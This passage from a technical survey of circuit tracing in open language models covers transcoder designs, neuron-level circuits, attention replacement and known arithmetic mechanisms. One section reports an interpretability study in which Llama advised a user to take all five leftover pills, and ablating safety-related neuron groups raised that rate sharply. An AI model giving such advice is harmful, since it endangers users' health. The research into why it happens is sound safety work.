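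The CLT-Forge run was small, with about a tenth of the tokens that Ameisen and colleagues used for the largest transcoder on their 18-layer research model. It also used OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages, so the resulting transcoder may contain few of the features that matter for an assistant's behaviour. Outsiders could already train cross-layer transcoders before CLT-Forge. EleutherAI had a library for it in August 2025, and cross-layer transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B became available in the same month. CLT-Forge adds a procedure that needs fewer computing resources and comes in one package with automatic labelling. It uses circuit-tracer to produce the graphs.

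### CodeCircuit

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) is one example of how outsiders use these tools. The researchers, from universities in Illinois, Edinburgh and Singapore and the company IQuest Research, asked whether the shape of an attribution graph reveals that a model has just written a faulty line of code. They used circuit-tracer with DeepMind's transcoders, so they didn't have to train their own.

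In one study, the chat version of Gemma-2-2B solved short programming problems in Python, Java and C++, and GPT-4o marked each line as correct or incorrect. The researchers computed an attribution graph for each line and reduced it to statistics such as the number of active features, the influence of the error nodes and how densely the nodes connect. They then trained a classifier to predict GPT-4o's marks from these statistics alone. This method doesn't require interpreting any features, which is the slowest part of circuit tracing.

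The paper measures success by AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a random incorrect line as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. Scores are given as percentages, and random guessing would score 50.

| Language | Attribution graphs | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.9 | 51.4 |
| Java | 68.1 | 57.5 |
| C++ | 72.2 | 59.1 |

The other methods mostly use the model's confidence in its own output, so the graphs seem to contain information that confidence doesn't capture. Their practical value is less clear, because to catch 95% of the incorrect Python lines, the classifier would also have to flag 78% of the correct ones. He and colleagues describe its transfer between languages as robust, but a classifier trained on one language and tested on another scored only between 53 and 62.

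Some of the classifier's success could also come from detecting how far down the program a line is. Once a line broke the task's requirements, GPT-4o had to mark every later line as incorrect, so later lines are more likely to be labeled incorrect, whatever the model was computing when it wrote them. Later lines also come with longer prompts, which activate more features, and the number of active features is one of the classifier's inputs. None of the competing methods in the paper uses line position, so the comparison can't rule out this explanation. The AUROC on Python also rose from about 80 to nearly 92 as the programs got longer. He and colleagues attribute this to richer internal activity, but a classifier that used only the line number might show the same pattern.

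They also traced one bug to a feature. In a binary search, the model wrote "high = mid", which can make the loop run forever. When they switched off a feature they interpreted as favouring a greedy match, the model wrote the correct "high = mid - 1". This is one example, and the paper doesn't report how often such repairs succeed.

To keep the graphs manageable, He et al. skipped every prompt longer than 550 characters, about a hundred words of English. Programming assistants work with files many times that length. The compute required would also discourage a company from running the method on every line its production model writes. Whether faulty reasoning leaves a mark in the graph is still a good research question to study in a 2-billion-parameter model. Testing a baseline that uses only the line number would be an easy next step, and anyone could do it with the same public tools.

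### Who trains the transcoders

The sets mentioned so far, along with one that Lin and colleagues describe from the OpenMOSS group at Fudan University, come from these sources:

| Model | Type of transcoder | Who trained it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Per-layer | Google DeepMind |
| Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | Per-layer | Hanna and colleagues, in the Anthropic Fellows programme |
| Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B | Cross-layer | Hanna and colleagues, in the Anthropic Fellows programme |
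| Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion | Per-layer | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma 3, 270 million and 1 billion | Cross-layer | Google DeepMind |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Cross-layer | *CLT-Forge* team |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Transcoders combined with features for attention | OpenMOSS, Fudan University |

The two sets from university-led teams are for models below 2 billion parameters. Every set in the table for a larger model came from a company or a company-supported project.

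It makes economic sense for companies to train transcoders and for outsiders to do much of the software maintenance. A set of transcoders takes the same compute to train whether one group uses it or a hundred do, and a company with enormous computing resources gives up relatively little by training it. Software needs people who will fix problems and add what users ask for, and academics and independent developers have done much of that work for circuit-tracer since its release. The arrangement is efficient as long as the companies are willing to continue it.

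DeepMind may not repeat an effort the size of Gemma Scope 2 for each new model, since its interpretability team has deprioritised fundamental research on tools such as sparse autoencoders. The team released Gemma Scope 2 in the hope that others would still find it useful. McDougall and colleagues say they are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures", but they list large-scale circuit analysis among the problems they want people to work on.

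Researchers can keep using what the companies have already released. The Gemma Scope 2 licence lets anyone copy and share the weights, and circuit-tracer's code is public. Neuronpedia's code has been open since March 2025 and was released with 4 terabytes of data (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). Anthropic helps fund the site, but someone else could host a copy if that funding stopped.

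These tools risk going out of date as new models are released. A transcoder approximates the layers of one particular model, so the Gemma 3 sets can't simply be reused for Gemma 4. In the second half of 2026, Neuronpedia lists sparse autoencoders for Gemma 4 from David Chanin, a developer of the open SAELens library, but nothing for that model from DeepMind. Chanin's work shows that an independent researcher can fill part of the gap, but sparse autoencoders can't replace transcoders in circuit-tracer because they don't approximate an MLP.

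Neuronpedia's own output has also shifted. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, covered circuit tracing in April 2026, but no post title has mentioned it since. Later posts announced natural language autoencoders in May, a viewer for attention heads in June, a method called the Jacobian lens in July and a faster general-purpose engine, interp-engine, at the end of August. The first three came from Anthropic researchers. Titles are weak evidence, and a faster engine could also help with tracing, but outsiders who rely on a shared platform should expect its priorities to change with those of the companies that supply it.

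Universities could maintain their own transcoders for models of up to about 9 billion parameters if they chose a few models and pooled their effort. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train a cross-layer transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. On an eight-GPU machine like the one the CLT-Forge team used, that training would take about 20 days if the work divides perfectly. A well-equipped university could manage that, particularly if several groups shared the result. With as many features and tokens as Anthropic used for Haiku, it would take about 20 months. For wide transcoders on larger models, universities will probably still depend on what the companies release.

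## Improving circuit tracing on GPT-2, Llama and Qwen

Training transcoders for a large model is so expensive that even a company has reason to choose a design before it starts. On a model with a hundred million parameters, a small team can train many designs and compare the resulting graphs. Researchers have used small open models to compare transcoders, to replace attention as well as the MLPs, and to trace circuits without transcoders.

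### Transcoder designs on GPT-2 Small

The joint study of August 2025, by researchers from five organisations, ran most of its comparisons on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with about 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Lindsey and colleagues trained each transcoder on 100 million tokens, about a thirtieth of what Ameisen and colleagues used for their largest run on the 18-layer model. They then traced 260 prompts and compared the replacement scores of designs with similar numbers of active features per token. A transcoder can usually raise its score by using more features, but this makes the graph harder to read.

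Cross-layer transcoders scored higher than per-layer ones, even with about the same number of parameters, but the per-layer results were not dramatically worse. The choice of the function f, which sets most activations to zero, made less difference. The team tried ReLU, which removes negative values, JumpReLU, which removes everything below a learned threshold, and TopK, which keeps only the k largest values. JumpReLU worked best in cross-layer transcoders but needed more tuning. The team also found it better to train a transcoder with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, and then prune the graph.

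Skip connections, the direct linear maps in many of DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, had mixed results. On GPT-2 Small, they reduced the reconstruction error of per-layer transcoders but did not raise replacement scores, which were lower in most settings. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the linear map passes on errors from earlier transcoders. Reconstruction error measures the map's whole output, including what comes from those errors, while the replacement score counts only what comes from features. On Llama-3.2-1B, the skip connection still had a net advantage, so the GPT-2 result isn't a reason to discard DeepMind's transcoders. But it does mean that a lower reconstruction error is not enough to show that a new design makes better graphs.

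### Counting the parameters

A cross-layer transcoder has to spend most of its parameters on decoders. Let L be the number of layers, F the number of features in each layer and d the width of the residual stream. Each feature has one encoder vector of length d, so the encoders have LFd parameters. A feature in the first layer needs L decoder vectors, one in the second layer needs L − 1, and one in the last layer needs a single vector, which adds up to L(L + 1)/2 sets of F decoder vectors. Leaving out the small bias terms, the total is

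LFd + FdL(L + 1)/2

A per-layer set has one encoder and one decoder for each feature, so a model with L layers, F features per layer and a hidden size of d needs 2LFd parameters. GPT-2 Small has L = 12 and d = 768, and with the values of F the team used, the two designs have almost the same number of parameters.

| Design | Features per layer | Encoder parameters | Decoder parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
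| Cross-layer | 32,768 | 0.30 billion | 1.96 billion | about 2.3 billion |
| Per-layer | 131,072 | 1.21 billion | 1.21 billion | about 2.4 billion |

Both are nearly 20 times the size of GPT-2 Small, but training them still takes little compute by the standards of language models. The cross-layer transcoder's 16-bit weights, and the 32-bit running averages that the usual training algorithm keeps for each weight, take up about 23 GB before gradients and activations, which fits on a single data-centre graphics card.

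The cross-layer transcoder produced better graphs with a quarter as many features, but each of its features needs more parameters as the model gets deeper. In a model with L layers, a cross-layer transcoder has (L + 3)/4 times as many parameters as a per-layer set with the same number of features, which is 3.75 times as many for 12 layers and 15.75 times for 60. With equal parameter counts in a 60-layer model, it would have only about a sixteenth as many features as the per-layer set. The ranking was the same on Llama-3.2-1B, but that model's 16 layers are too few to show which design would do better in a large production model.

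The team also tried an incremental cross-layer transcoder, in which features from different layers share the decoders that write to a given layer. Its parameter count grows in proportion to depth instead of depth squared. On its own it did about as well as a set of per-layer transcoders of the same size, and with a skip connection it roughly matched the full cross-layer design. The team was still investigating this result when it published. If it holds in deeper models, universities could train something close to a cross-layer transcoder for models where they can't train the full version.

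### A closer copy with a slightly worse graph

Researchers normally train each transcoder to match the output of its own layer. When all the transcoders run together without error nodes to correct them, small mistakes in early layers change the inputs to later ones. An obvious remedy is to train all the transcoders a little further so that the replacement model's final predictions match the original model's. The team tried this and abandoned it, but it is the most instructive experiment in the study.

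Lindsey and colleagues did this for a per-layer set with skip connections on GPT-2. They measured the gap between the two models' predictions with KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and increases as distributions become more different.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from GPT-2's predictions (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.20 |
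| Share of MLP output variance left unexplained (lower is better) | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score (higher is better) | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The replacement model became much better at predicting GPT-2's output, but error nodes accounted for slightly more of the influence in its graphs. The later transcoders may have learned to compensate for the earlier ones' mistakes. This would improve the output without making the intermediate steps more faithful, because GPT-2 has no such mistakes to correct.

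The result matters because matching the original model's output is the most natural way to judge a replacement model, and is easy to measure. On this evidence, a group that improved its replacement model's predictions by 40% would also have to show that its graphs had improved before it claimed to have improved circuit tracing, or before a company adopted the change for its own models.

The score fell only slightly, and the result came from one design on one model, so it does not show that fine-tuning generally makes graphs worse. The team notes that it may have needed to give reconstruction more weight or train end to end in some other way. The replacement score is also an imperfect guide because it measures how much influence passes through features, not whether those features match the model's own mechanism. For example, transcoders can distort how a model represents numbers and still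 score well.

The fine-tuning experiment did not require a company's resources, although three of the five organisations in this study are AI companies and two of those train production models. A university group could repeat the experiment on GPT-2 with different weights on the two objectives, and with cross-layer transcoders, for much less than the cost of training one transcoder for a large model.

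### Replacing attention in Qwen3-1.7B

All of these designs leave attention unchanged, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, still describes as the standard method. The resulting graphs have the gap seen in the Aunt Sally example.

The OpenMOSS team also replaces attention, building on Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which He, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. An ordinary attention layer has relatively few heads, and each may do several unrelated jobs. Lorsa imitates the layer with thousands of heads, only a few of them active at a time. Each Lorsa head writes along a single direction in the residual stream, so people can interpret and label it much like a transcoder feature. In automated tests, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as sparse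 autoencoder features.

For Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, OpenMOSS combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls a complete replacement model. According to Neuronpedia's listed configuration, each layer has about 16,000 Lorsa heads, and the number of active heads is set at 64. In the graph, Lorsa heads appear as triangles between the circles for transcoder features.

The replacement also makes it possible to explain where a head looks. The extent to which position i attends to position j depends on a score. Leaving out the rescaling and the adjustment for word order, the score is xᵢᵀMxⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual vectors at the two positions and M is a matrix that belongs to the head. If each residual vector is approximately a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

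score ≈ Σ aₚ · b_q · (vₚᵀMv_q)

Here aₚ is the activation of feature p at the attending position, b_q is the activation of feature q at the position it attends to, and vₚ and v_q are the directions that the two features write. For example, if the activations are 3 and 2 and the interaction is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. In the Aunt Sally prompt, a large term would probably pair "the current word is Aunt" with "the previous word was Aunt". Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* shows the largest pairs for each Lorsa head and the single features that contribute most.

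Anthropic has worked on the same problem. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) also explains attention patterns through pairs of features and adds the explanations to attribution graphs. According to an update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the company first tried an ambitious approach to attention, an "Attention Replacement Layer", before its researchers turned to narrower studies. OpenMOSS has developed the replacement approach into a public tool, so people outside both groups can find out where the approach works.

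Replacing attention with a Lorsa layer can introduce errors, because the layer reproduces the original imperfectly. A standard graph has no approximation error in attention on the prompt being traced, because the researcher uses the model's real attention patterns and weights. Neuronpedia's two announcements include no replacement score for the Qwen model and no comparison with a standard graph of the same prompt. Until someone makes that comparison, users can't tell how much of the extra explanation to believe. Multiple-choice questions would be a good place to start, since the standard method failed on one in Haiku.

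Researchers can also simplify attention by changing the model instead of approximating it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares GPT-2 with a version trained further to make its attention sparse. Across ten attribution graphs, the sparse version needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the effect between features. Its graphs are much easier to read, but they describe the retrained model. To explain a production model this way, a company would have to deploy the sparse version or show that it computes its answers in the same way as the production model.

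### Tracing neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Transcoders are necessary only if individual neurons are a poor unit for tracing. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by tracing circuits directly through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They work at Stanford and at Transluce, a non-profit research lab.

Arora and colleagues first changed the units that make up a circuit. In Llama, each neuron computes two numbers, g and u, from the MLP's input vector. Its activation is SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU is a smooth function that mostly suppresses negative values. A final matrix then mixes the activations of all the neurons to produce the layer's output. Earlier comparisons had often treated the entries of that output as the "neurons". When Arora and colleagues used the activations before mixing, they needed circuits only about a hundredth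 of the size.

The second change was a better way of scoring each neuron's importance, a method called RelP:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its activity.
2. Freeze the attention patterns and the denominators that rescale vectors, as in ordinary circuit tracing. SiLU(g) equals g multiplied by a number s that depends on g, so freeze s as well. Each neuron is then s × g × u, with s constant.
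3. Compute gradients backwards from the output, halving them wherever g and u multiply each other.
4. Multiply each neuron's activation by its gradient, and keep the neurons with the largest results.
5. Repeat the calculation from each remaining neuron, blocking paths through the MLP layers in between, to find the direct effects of earlier neurons on it.

The halving prevents double counting. If s = 1, g = 3 and u = 2, the neuron's activation is 6. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives g and u contributions of 6 each, or 12 in total. Halving them brings the total back to 6, so the contributions still add up correctly when they pass through many layers. All the scores in step 4 come from a single backward pass, whereas integrated gradients, the older method in the study, used ten.

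To test the circuits, the researchers went back to the unmodified model. They used prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has", and measured m, the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one. They then replaced every neuron outside the circuit with its average value and measured m again. Faithfulness is

(m with only the circuit intact − m with everything averaged) / (m of the full model − m with everything averaged)

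A perfect circuit scores 1 when everything outside it is averaged, and 0 in the reverse test, when the circuit is averaged and everything else is left intact. With 300 pairs of prompts used to find the circuit and 40 new pairs to test it, about 200 neurons came close to perfect scores on both tests. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each position. The neuron circuits were about as small as circuits made from sparse autoencoder features, and neurons were also competitive in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

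This is strong evidence that a few hundred neurons can control one grammatical choice, but it doesn't show that people can read the circuit. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. The numerical comparison was with sparse autoencoders, not the transcoders that attribution graphs normally use.

For a closer comparison with attribution graphs, Arora and colleagues traced how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answers when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a circuit of 257 neurons, picked out 23 whose labels seemed meaningful, and sorted these into the groups that Anthropic had found in Haiku, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a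 single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

The interventions show that these neurons matter. The resemblance to Haiku is less convincing, because the researchers knew which groups to look for and left more than 200 neurons out of the diagram. Some of the labels also fit loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words that end in "un".

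### Grouping and labelling with ADAG

Sorting hundreds of neurons by hand takes even longer than sorting transcoder features, and Arora and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. The same four researchers automated the job in a follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *ADAG* starts from a neuron graph and gives each neuron two profiles. One records how much of the neuron's activation comes from each earlier word in the prompt, and the other records how much the neuron adds to each candidate for the next word.

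Researchers usually label a neuron by looking at the texts where it fires most strongly. These labels explain little if the neuron responds to something far back in the prompt. In Llama, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers.

ADAG measures how similar two neurons are on each profile and takes the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is high only when both are high. It then sorts the neurons into as many groups as the researcher chooses. One language model proposes several descriptions of each group, and a second predicts the profile from each description alone. ADAG labels the group with the description whose predictions correlate best with the real profile.

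Arora and colleagues compared these labels with an expert's for eight groups from the Texas circuit. For the words that activate a group, the expert's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.78 and the language model's 0.77. For the group's effect on the next word, the language model did better, at 0.81 against 0.65. The comparison was not quite even, because the language model was scored on the best of 20 attempts and another language model did the scoring.

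ADAG ran from start to finish on the capitals questions without a person sorting the neurons. Switching off a group it labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off most other groups had little effect.

The researchers also applied ADAG to a safety problem. When an annoyed user says they have five pills left over and have forgotten which one to take, Llama advised taking all five in 28% of responses. This harmful advice rose to 88% of responses when the researchers switched off a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect", and to 90% when they doubled the activity of 23 neurons that respond to the user's word "ridiculous".

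These effects are large, and a developer could use them to work out why the prompt succeeds. But two of the five groups in the published table have the opposite effect to the one their labels suggest. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled its rate to 56%. Researchers need to intervene on the groups even when the labels look clear, because a label can predict a group's profile well and still mislead a reader about what the group does.

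### Are neurons as good as transcoders?

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) made the direct comparison missing from the Llama study. It examined 13 public transcoder sets for models of 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the later layers, these copies accounted for more than half of all feature activity.

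The other features look less dependable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting point, and counted the features that appeared in both. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 recurred. Nearly half of those were copies of the layer's neurons, which number 20,480 if positive and negative activations count separately. A feature that disappears when someone retrains the transcoder may still describe something real, but it is weak evidence about how the model works.

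Shabalin and Piotrowski also built replacement models from the 50 or so most active neurons in each layer. After light training of a linear correction, these models had a lower KL divergence from the original model than transcoders did, but a much higher reconstruction error. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn doesn't affect the model's behaviour. This conclusion calls for caution because they trained the correction partly on KL divergence. In the 2025 fine-tuning result, similar training also lowered the KL divergence of GPT-2's transcoders but didn't improve their graphs. On replacement score, the neuron graphs did worse than graphs from DeepMind's transcoders at the sizes people normally use, but no worse than graphs from TopK transcoders.

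Transcoders have a clear advantage over neurons on narrow concepts. For about 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature fired most strongly on the phrase itself. For neurons, the figure was close to zero. Neurons are also harder to interpret when weakly active, because a neuron with a clear meaning at full strength often responds to other things at lower levels.

A preliminary result in the same paper raises doubts about cross-layer transcoders, which did best in 2025. In public sets for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the features that relied most on their connections to later layers were the least similar to any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that these connections may not reflect the original model's computation. If they are right, the design with the highest replacement score could be describing shortcuts that exist only in the transcoder. They looked at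 only two narrow transcoders, so the question is still open. Researchers can settle it only on models whose computation they already know.

### What neurons would save on a large model

A group that traces neurons can skip training transcoders, the most resource-intensive part of circuit tracing. It also doesn't need training data that resembles the developer's own, and it doesn't have to wait for a company to release transcoders for each new model. Companies could also trace neurons in every snapshot of a model during training, without first fitting a transcoder to each one.

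A research group still needs the weights and enough memory to run the whole model and compute gradients through it. Finding the edges takes a separate backward pass for each neuron in the circuit, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their code uses the hardware inefficiently because it runs these passes one after another. They also had ready-made descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, which a new model would lack. ADAG reduces that problem because it labels only the groups of neurons that appear in a circuit.

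Arora and colleagues write that their approach is tractable for large models because it doesn't require loading sparse autoencoders into memory, but their own experiments stop at 9 billion parameters. *ADAG* extends its analyses to Qwen3 32B, and Shabalin and Piotrowski used neurons to look for signs of distress in Gemma 3 27B. So the method already works on a model slightly larger than any for which circuit-tracer lists ready-made transcoders. This is useful for outsiders, but it is far from showing that tracing with neurons works on the largest open models.

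Apart from size, another difficulty is that most of the largest open-weight models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through a few of many separate MLPs. Nearly all the evidence for using neurons comes from models without this design, but the early signs are encouraging. In Gemma 4 26B, which has experts, single neurons matched two-word phrases in 20% of cases, far more often than in any of the other models tested. Transcoders may also be a poor alternative to neurons in these models. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise making a transcoder at least four times as wide as the MLP it imitates, and they recommend against using transcoders on mixture-of-experts models because the experts together contain so many neurons.

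## Checking circuit tracing against mechanisms already known

A high replacement score doesn't guarantee that a graph matches the model's own mechanism, so researchers also test the method on behaviours already explained by other means. They have tried it on two simple number tasks, choosing a later year and adding two-digit numbers. In both, the transcoder features looked more like entries in a lookup table than the earlier explanation did.

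### Greater-than in GPT-2 Small

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with two digits above 32, and it usually does. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, ran it on 10,000 sentences of this kind. On average, the total probability of the later years exceeded that of the other years by 81.7 percentage points. (Michael Hanna later co-wrote circuit-tracer.)

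"How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?" used path patching to find the parts of GPT-2 that make it predict an end year later than the start year. Each sentence had a second version whose start year ended in 01, so that nearly any end year would be correct. GPT-2 then ran on the original sentence, but with the activity along one path, such as from the MLP in layer 10 straight to the output, replaced by activity from the 01 version. If GPT-2 gave more probability to end years that were too early, the path mattered.

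In the circuit, a few attention heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence, where the last four MLPs (8 to 11) use it. MLPs 9 and 10 promote later years, MLP 11 promotes roughly the next 50 years, and MLP 8 mostly feeds the other three. When only this circuit received the original sentence and the rest of GPT-2 received the 01 version, the margin was still 72.7 points. When the two inputs were swapped, it fell to −36.6 points.

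No single neuron in these MLPs can compare two years. The correct pattern of support across the possible end years changes with the start year, but each neuron adds one fixed pattern, which its activation only strengthens or weakens. However, when Hanna and colleagues added together the contributions of the ten most important neurons in MLP 10, the combined output roughly matched the greater-than operation.

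*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, returned to the task in 2025 with a cross-layer transcoder. Goodfire trained the transcoder on 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. It had 589,824 features, of which about 79 were active per token, and a token accuracy of 59%, which Goodfire considers consistent with the results of Ameisen and colleagues.

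The team traced one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and took the 16 features with the strongest effect on each of the ten top outputs. It then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different start years and measured how much each feature promoted every possible end year. These are some of the features it selected by hand as especially clear or interesting:

| Feature | Start years for which it has an effect | End years it promotes |
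|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Almost any | Above 12, and most strongly above 60 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | 10 to about 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low years, which is often the wrong direction |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even years |

The two accounts broadly agree. Most of the features in the graph lie on routes from the "11" in the start year to the end of the prompt, and the most influential ones promote larger numbers. Goodfire found them without the earlier study's laborious experiments. But some of Goodfire's highest-ranking features depend much less on the start year than the neurons in the earlier study do, and others work only in a very narrow range. The odd-even feature has no clear counterpart in the 2023 account. It ranked sixth of 146 features for the output "20", and in ordinary text it fires before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and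 cons".

Goodfire suggests that its use of a single prompt explains part of the difference. Combining results from many prompts, as Hanna and colleagues did, might have removed some of the distracting features. A search that starts from 1711 will also tend to find features for numbers near 11, and Goodfire expects other start years to have narrow features of their own. Another possible cause is the measurement, which considers each feature in isolation and was designed for ordinary transformers. Goodfire does not report switching these features off in GPT-2, so their influence in the graph is still a hypothesis about the model.

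### How sparse training favours narrow features

Lindsey and colleagues, in the joint study of August 2025, think the narrowness is probably a result of how training rewards sparse transcoders. A small invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that the start year can only be 1, 2 or 3 and the end year runs from 1 to 4. Two sets of three features give exactly the same answers:

| Start year | Correct end years | Active features, narrow set | Active features, broad set |
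|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | "is 1" | "is at most 1", "is at most 2", "is at most 3" |
| 2 | 3, 4 | "is 2" | "is at most 2", "is at most 3" |
| 3 | 4 | "is 3" | "is at most 3" |

Each narrow feature promotes every later year, while each broad feature promotes just one. For example, "is at most 2" promotes 3. The narrow set needs one active feature per prompt and the broad set needs two on average. A training objective that penalises active features will therefore favour the narrow set, even if the original model uses the broad one.

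So a graph full of narrow features is weak evidence that GPT-2 has a separate rule for each start year. A feature such as 425104, which promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790, is not necessarily a mistake, because each transcoder feature, like a neuron, adds a fixed pattern, and only the sum of all the patterns has to be right.

### Adding 57 and 39 on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the vector for a number a is approximately

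h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where the matrix C places these nine values in the residual stream. The first value grows in a straight line. Each cosine and sine pair is a point on a circle that completes one turn every T numbers, like the hand of a clock. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and the researchers use that name for the whole structure.

To add two numbers, a model can add their angles on each circle. For 57 + 39, after dropping full turns, this gives:

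| T | Angle for 57 | Angle for 39 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | The answer is even |
| 5 | 144° | 288° | 72° | It leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 324° | 216° | It ends in 6 |
| 100 | 205.2° | 140.4° | 345.6° | It is 96, or 96 plus a multiple of 100 |

The straight-line part distinguishes 96 from 196. The line and the T = 100 circle would be enough if the vectors were exact, but neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6° apart. Neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on the T = 10 circle, so a model with noisy vectors can read the last digit from it more reliably.

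In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two helices to the end of the prompt. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a different sum and replaced the vector for the first number with the fitted helix of the original number. They then measured how much the score of the original answer rose. At the best layer, it rose by 7.21 with the fitted helix, 8.34 with the real vector, and 6.13 with a standard statistical summary that had the same number of dimensions as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

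### The same sum in an attribution graph

In the graph that Ameisen and colleagues made for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one path estimated the total's rough size by combining "about 36" and "about 60" into a total near 92. On another path, which handled the last digit, a lookup-table feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 promoted totals ending in 5. If Haiku adds 57 and 39 in the same way, a feature for "ends in 7 plus ends in 9" would promote totals ending in 6, and the rough-size path would narrow the choice to 96.

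Interventions support the lookup account. When the researchers reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features, Haiku answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91 instead of the 92 that the same reasoning predicts, and the team warns against reading too much into such numbers. The features also affect answers outside plain arithmetic. In one academic citation, Haiku had to work out a journal's publication year from its volume number. Lindsey and colleagues report in the Haiku study that replacing the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9" changed the answer from 1995 to 1998.

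Some intermediate step of this kind is unavoidable. A feature fires when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. If each input carries information about only one of the two numbers, the feature's weighted sums for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as its weighted sums for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't fire only for totals of 5. The same argument applies to the model's own neurons. The argument doesn't establish whether the intermediate step is a table of digit pairs or part of a trigonometric formula.

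The two accounts have a lot in common. The path for the last digit does the same job as the T = 10 circle, and the rough path does the same job as the line and the T = 100 circle. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, also found separate components for the rough size of the answer and for properties such as whether it is even. Ameisen and colleagues call their work complementary to the helix study and point out that some important features in Haiku, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit a description made of circles, so the helix may be missing something too.

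Lindsey and colleagues are more critical of the graphs in the joint study, where they write that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures. In the case of the T = 10 circle, ten features, one for each last digit, could reproduce every point exactly with one feature active at a time. Using cosine and sine instead would require two active values for most digits, so the sparsity penalty favours the ten separate features. In the graph, 7 then looks no closer to 8 than to 2. The output is unchanged, and the ten decoder vectors would still contain the circle, but a reader who sees only a list of labelled features has no reason to look for it.

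The lookup features come from Haiku and the helix from three other models, so the findings might differ because the models themselves add differently. A fairer test would apply both methods to Llama 3.1 8B, where Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix and Arora and colleagues have already traced circuits through neurons.

### What a single prompt can explain

Learning how a model adds any two numbers requires comparing many sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix to the numbers from 0 to 99. A single sum could not have revealed the helix, because each number gives only one point on each of its circles.

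Researchers can also study transcoder features across many prompts. Ameisen and colleagues recorded Haiku's features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and examined the virtual weights between features that were active on at least ten of those sums. Most of the connections made sense, and together they formed a more general version of the circuit for 36 + 59. The virtual weights were much harder to interpret without the restriction to one task, because many large ones connect features that are never active together.

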